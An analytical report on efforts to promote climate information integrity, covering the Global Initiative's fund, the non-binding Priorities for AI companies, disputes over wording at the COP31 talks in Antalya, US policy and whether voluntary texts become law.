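When the Initiative began in November 2024, its founders hoped to raise $10 million to $15 million within three years. Two years later, Brazil and Germany have contributed a total of $3.2 million, about a third of the lower target. The world spent an estimated $1.14 trillion on advertising in 2025, or about $2.2 million a minute, which is roughly Germany's entire contribution.

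Most of that advertising is unrelated to the climate, so the oil industry's spending on climate-related communication is a fairer comparison. The research group InfluenceMap estimated that five large oil companies spent about $750 million on it in 2021. The two contributions to the fund total less than 0.5% of that amount.

One good investigation can expose a campaign that cost far more, so the fund can be useful without matching this spending. But researchers will spend $100,000 quickly if they have to work out by hand who paid for each advertisement and where it appeared. If platforms and exchanges opened their records to researchers as well as advertisers, the same grant could pay for investigations of many more campaigns.

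## What force the recommendations have

The Priorities are not binding. The UN News story that Global Issues republished calls them "guidance", and an AI company that ignores them breaks no law or promise. The Global Initiative wants governments to write information integrity into texts with more force. Some of its members tried to do this in the negotiations in Antalya and mostly failed, while several governments announced their own plans outside the talks.

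### Four grades of commitment

| Grade | Example | Who agreed to it | What follows if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The Priorities (2026) | The three co-chairs | At most, criticism |
| Declaration | The Belém Declaration (2025) | The governments that signed it | Criticism for breaking a promise |
| Negotiated decision | The Mutirão decision (2025) | All parties to the Paris Agreement | Complaints at later sessions, but no penalty |
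| Law with penalties | The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) | EU lawmakers, on behalf of everyone it covers | Fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover |

Companies never agreed to the Priorities, so critics can call a company that ignores them secretive but not dishonest. A government that signed the Belém Declaration made a promise that no court can enforce, but journalists and opposition politicians at home can quote it against the government.

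A negotiated decision carries more weight because countries that dislike it have also accepted it. But most COP decisions aren't legally binding. Even the Paris Agreement, which is a treaty, leaves compliance to a committee that has to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that COP decisions can still help judges interpret the climate treaties.

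The force of a recommendation depends largely on its verb. If parties "recognise" something, nobody has to act on it. Parties use "encourages" to ask for action and "requests" to ask more firmly, while "decides" can create meetings, reports and work for UN staff. In UNFCCC's draft *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), from Antalya, parties would have decided to set up a work programme on mountains, with two rounds of dialogues, a report and a high-level event at COP32. Information integrity has never had anything similar. The United Nations describes the text adopted in Belém as acknowledging the need to tackle climate disinformation and pledging to promote information integrity, which is a statement of intent.

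In December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its advertisement library was inadequate and it obstructed researchers who wanted its public data. The UN Global Principles and the Belém Declaration call for much the same transparency, but X could ignore them without penalty. EU law also requires risk assessments from the largest platforms, marks on synthetic content and records of AI models' energy use. None of these duties requires a company to test its chatbot's climate answers or to publish all four of its footprints.

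### The dispute in the ACE talks

Signatories of the Belém Declaration promised to bring information integrity into Action for Climate Empowerment (ACE). The timing suited them because the action plan under ACE's ten-year work programme, which runs until 2031, ended in 2026. At COP30, parties agreed to hold workshops and start shaping a new plan if they could find the money, according to ClimaTalk (2026).

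Negotiators were already arguing over the wording in Bonn, where they meet each June to prepare for the COP. In a note of 16 June, the UNFCCC recorded two bracketed options for a planned event on education, which would discuss access to either "quality climate information" or "robust climate information".

In Antalya the EU proposed that the new plan cover misinformation, disinformation and the denial of science, protect people on the front line and refer to the IPCC. Norway, the United Kingdom and Iceland supported the proposal, followed by Brazil and Mexico. Fabre, who monitored the talks for QuotaClimat, reports that the whole proposal entered the draft, but almost all of it in brackets.

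Saudi Arabia wanted brackets around "information integrity" wherever it appeared, which would let negotiators delete it at the end. It also objected to "best available science", saying that science can be biased. The Holy See, which is a party to the climate convention, called "information integrity" unclear. Fabre replies that the term was already in the decision adopted in Belém. This shows that the term is not new, but it does not address the complaint that it is vague, which researchers who support the aim have also made.

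Other additions met less resistance. By 18 November the draft mentioned the media, scientists and people who work in culture, as well as media and digital education, which Brazil and Mexico had requested. China proposed a reference to the IPCC, which entered the draft without brackets.

Wrobleski (2026), in *Na COP31, a informação também está em disputa*, reports that the next day's draft no longer included the measures against climate disinformation after Russia, Saudi Arabia and Paraguay opposed them. A measure to protect journalists remained in a weaker form.

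Fabre works for a campaign group and Wrobleski was writing an opinion piece, so neither was a neutral source. But they agree on Saudi Arabia's role, and the note from Bonn confirms that similar wording was in dispute five months earlier. Fabre and Wrobleski both wrote before the conference ended on 22 November, and the wording of the final ACE decision remains unconfirmed.

Parties seem to have adopted an ACE action plan. Chatterjee and Kung's (2026) detailed account of the closing session, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, lists the subjects on which parties failed to agree, and ACE isn't among them. If parties did adopt a plan, it probably resembled the draft of 19 November, because one determined country can keep a deleted phrase from returning. If they didn't, the UNFCCC's rules automatically put the unfinished item on the next session's agenda.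 ACE would have no action plan in the meantime, and parties would argue over the bracketed text again.

### One mention in the research talks

A separate group of negotiators deals with climate research and observation under the UNFCCC's scientific advisory body. In June the group accepted a whole paragraph on information integrity, but in Antalya it kept only half a sentence. In the draft of 13 November, UNFCCC's *Research and systematic observation* (2026), the body noted the need to support "open science and the integrity of climate change information".

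The word order in "the integrity of climate change information" makes integrity a property of the information itself, as in the older computing sense of the term. A government could satisfy the clause by keeping its temperature records accurate, without doing anything about the press, advertising or chatbots. The clause also does not specify who should act.

According to Fabre, Brazil, the EU and Iceland defended the subject, while the Arab Group, which includes Saudi Arabia, blocked any reference to misinformation or disinformation, as it had since Belém. The draft contains neither word and names the IPCC only once, in a list of organisations that made statements at the opening session. Both details match her account.

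The Arab Group's stated reason was that no single body can represent science. This is partly true. The same draft relies on the World Meteorological Organization for its figure on global temperature between January and September 2026, because the IPCC publishes reports too rarely to supply one. India and other developing countries have also argued for years that many emissions scenarios the IPCC assesses are unfair to poor countries.

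But a negotiator can accept both points and still call the IPCC's reports the best available assessment of what causes warming. Because scientists may be biased, it makes sense to have hundreds of them check one another's work, as the IPCC does. The Arab Group had itself agreed in June to welcome progress on the panel's next report. Chile proposed naming the IPCC as an example of the best available science, which would have left room for other sources.

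The group also lost a passage on how to bring warming back to 1.5 °C. The passage was in the draft of 13 November, but Fabre reports that Russia, India and the Arab Group had it removed the next day. That evening the chair issued draft conclusions (UNFCCC, *Research and systematic observation*, 2026). Chairs normally do this once delegates have settled the wording, so the conclusions probably kept the one mention of integrity, which Fabre still described as present on 18 November. Even if the body adopted them, such conclusions rank below a COP decision.

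### The cover decision

A cover decision is the text in which a COP presidency tries to gather the conference's main political messages. The Mutirão decision served as the cover decision in Belém. The first Antalya draft appeared on 16 November. It had 144 paragraphs, one of which (paragraph 45) recognised information integrity.

The paragraph in the draft cover decision was a smaller success than it looked, because it showed that somebody had asked for the subject but not that anyone else had agreed to it. Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026) described the draft as a "grab-bag" of the parties' priorities, some of which stood no chance. The presidency said that the text was "not intended to reflect consensus".

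The second draft, on 19 November, had 80 paragraphs. Carbon Brief's *NEW: Second draft 'cover decision' at COP31* (2026) noted that it no longer mentioned fossil fuels or a proposed $120 billion goal for adaptation finance. According to Wrobleski, it no longer mentioned information integrity either. The section on progress and context doesn't cover the subject, though it includes a paragraph on threats to long-term climate records.

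Opponents may have asked for the deletion, as they did in the ACE talks. It may also be that nobody fought hard enough to keep the phrase. The presidency removed 64 paragraphs in three days, and a government with limited influence would probably have used it on money or fossil fuels instead.

None of this affected the outcome, because the longest COP in history ended without a cover decision. The presidency issued a last version, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), at two in the morning on 22 November. Its opening section recalled the Mutirão decision, but for its paragraph on investment plans. The parties failed to agree on the text that afternoon.

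Accounts differ over who was to blame. Carbon Brief's *COP31: Key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Antalya* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, which covers the talks from the developing countries' side, blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They say many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite its weaknesses on finance. Neither account gives information integrity as a cause.

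The Mutirão decision still stands, so the phrase keeps the place it gained in Belém. But the final night exposed an obstacle to turning the Priorities into a negotiated text. Chatterjee and Kung's sources say that some developing countries refused to join a consensus on a cover decision that included any voluntary initiative. They had in mind Brazil's roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but the Belém Declaration and the Priorities are also voluntary initiatives backed by Brazil. One negotiator suggested that the presidency issue its own declaration instead, but the subject already has a voluntary declaration.

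Parties could make such refusals less decisive by allowing votes. The EU will propose changes to the consensus model, according to a Financial Times report cited in Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026). However, the UNFCCC's rules of procedure have remained a draft since the 1990s because countries couldn't agree on when to vote. Any change would also need the consent of countries that benefit from consensus. Decision-making was on the agenda in Antalya, but the parties didn't finish the item and will take it up again at COP32.

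### What governments announced outside the talks

Governments that wanted to act didn't have to wait for the others. Fabre lists these announcements from the conference:

| Country | Announcement |
|---|---|
| Australia | Joined the Global Initiative |
| Colombia | Signed the Belém Declaration |
| Germany | Paid into the Global Fund and launched a national roadmap |
| France | Announced a national plan |
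| South Africa | Is setting up a working group and a national strategy |

Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg were considering roadmaps. QuotaClimat had spent part of its time in Antalya persuading countries to make such commitments, so Fabre had an interest in presenting them as progress. Australia and Colombia completed a formal step and Germany committed money, but the French plan and the South African strategy will matter only if they contain measures. None of the announcements, as Fabre describes them, concerns AI.

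South Africa's national strategy on information integrity is the most surprising, because in June the government was reluctant to use the term at all. The government has either changed its mind or found a meaning it can accept.

Campaigners were jubilant, and on 18 November Lazzeri (2026) wrote in *The only point of no return we wanted to reach* that climate information integrity had passed its point of no return: "There is no going back." The next day, the phrase "climate information integrity" disappeared from the draft cover decision. She may still be right about the coalition, which grew during the conference, but the negotiated texts became weaker on the issue.

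### The United States and the AI companies

Many of the largest AI developers are American, so the US government's attitude affects how much the Priorities can achieve. The US had left the UN climate process before the conference began, and its AI policy conflicts with both aims of the Priorities. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government called for the national standards institute, NIST, to remove references to misinformation and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. Companies around the world use that guidance voluntarily, and the co-chairs hope they will use the Priorities in much the same way.

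The Trump administration defends its position on free speech grounds. In a January 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump accused the previous government of using the fight against misinformation to suppress opinions it disliked. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. Many human rights groups also worry about official censorship, but that worry is a poor argument against publishing electricity and water use.

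These measures predate the Priorities, but they make compliance riskier for American companies. A company that published an assessment of its climate answers could be accused at home of political bias, especially if it corrected answers that gave equal weight to climate denial. The assessment would use the IPCC as its standard, and in the week after the conference Carbon Brief's briefing carried the headline "Trump slurs IPCC".

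The closest guide to how AI companies will respond is how they received the Antalya AI Pledge. It asked less of them than the Priorities do, and Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign. The Priorities are harder to refuse openly because companies apparently have nothing to sign. The first sign of compliance would be a company publishing an assessment of its chatbot's climate answers, or a yearly footprint with a stated boundary, whether or not it mentioned the Priorities.

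### What the Belém signatories have done

The Declaration is a year older than the Priorities and gives some idea of what a voluntary text achieves. Its signatories kept their most specific promise, which was to support information integrity in the ACE talks. The EU made the main proposal and Brazil backed it, but they lost, which suggests that a declaration has little power over governments that haven't signed it.

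The signatories also promised to strengthen international cooperation through the Global Initiative. The number of signatories has more than doubled since the launch, and Germany has joined Brazil in paying into the fund. In June 2026 Ana Toni, COP30's chief executive, called information integrity one of the Brazilian presidency's most tangible outcomes, according to COP30's *Information Integrity*.

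Signatories have made less progress at home. The Forum on Information and Democracy, which had helped to draft the Declaration, announced in *Information integrity at COP30* that it would develop a concrete national plan of action for each signatory "in the coming months". France and Germany signed at the launch but announced their national plans only a year later, in Antalya. Brazil acted sooner, with its national chapter.

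The EU took the best-known national measure, adding information integrity to its climate plan, two months before it endorsed the Declaration, so the measure can't be a result of signing. The EU's law on platforms is even older. The EU probably signed because it already agreed with the text, and the same may be true of other early signatories.

The limited domestic action so far isn't proof of failure, because a year is a short time in which to pass a law. The record would look worse if France, Germany and South Africa had still not published their plans by COP32 in November 2027.

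### Whether voluntary texts change anything

Voluntary texts give people a shared vocabulary. The term "information integrity" appeared in a UN policy brief in 2023 and in a decision of all the Paris Agreement's parties in 2025. Negotiators can more easily defend a phrase that governments have used before, as Fabre did when she answered the Holy See. The Priorities could do the same for "AI footprint". They name carbon, water and land alongside energy, so it would be clear that a company publishing only its electricity use had left something out.

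Lawmakers sometimes turn voluntary texts into legal duties. In 2018 Facebook, Google and Twitter signed a voluntary EU code of practice on disinformation. In 2025 the European Commission brought the code's successor into the framework of the Digital Services Act, so auditors now check whether the largest platforms that signed it keep their commitments. In 2011 the UN endorsed voluntary principles on business and human rights, and six years later France passed a law that requires large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers.

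Investors can also apply pressure. In 2017 a task force set up by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, recommended that companies disclose the risks climate change poses to their business. Large investors asked for the disclosures so they could compare companies, and in 2022 the United Kingdom made disclosure compulsory for its largest firms. Data centres' electricity and water use affects costs and planning permission, so shareholders also have a financial reason to ask AI companies to disclose it. They have less reason to care whether a chatbot gives good answers in Swahili. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders control most of the votes and can defeat any shareholder resolution.

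Many campaigners think voluntary texts are not enough. In an open letter during COP30, CAAD (2025) praised Brazil's leadership but called for a decision that went beyond recognition to "mandatory, verifiable action from all Parties". Down To Earth's *COP30* reports that 375 organisations and experts signed an open letter supporting binding frameworks for governments, platforms and corporations. Camille Grenier, head of the Forum on Information and Democracy, welcomed the Declaration but said that "we desperately need to move beyond declarations of good intentions".

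Critics of voluntary schemes argue that the members a scheme most needs will leave as soon as membership becomes inconvenient. Twitter left the EU code in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company and cut the staff who dealt with disinformation. Governments can also use a voluntary scheme as an excuse, since a minister who has signed a declaration can tell campaigners that the government is already acting. It's hard to know how often that happens, because nobody can observe the laws that governments would otherwise have passed.

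CAAD wanted mandatory action from all parties, but any rule on this subject that all 198 would accept in the near future would require almost nothing. In Antalya, just three governments got much milder wording removed from a plan about education and public awareness. Binding rules are more likely to come from individual countries or the EU.

The voluntary texts that later became law were specific enough for an auditor to check, and a government with power over the companies wanted to use them. The request for footprints could become specific enough to audit once companies agree on a boundary, and the ITU's guidelines already offer one. The request for an assessment of climate answers is further from being auditable because it has no agreed method or threshold.

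The EU is the obvious candidate to turn either request into law, because it has endorsed the Declaration and already regulates both platforms and AI. But the Commission has been trying to simplify its digital rules since late 2025, and that effort led to the extra months for marking synthetic content. New reporting duties for AI companies would conflict with the Commission's aim of reducing such duties.
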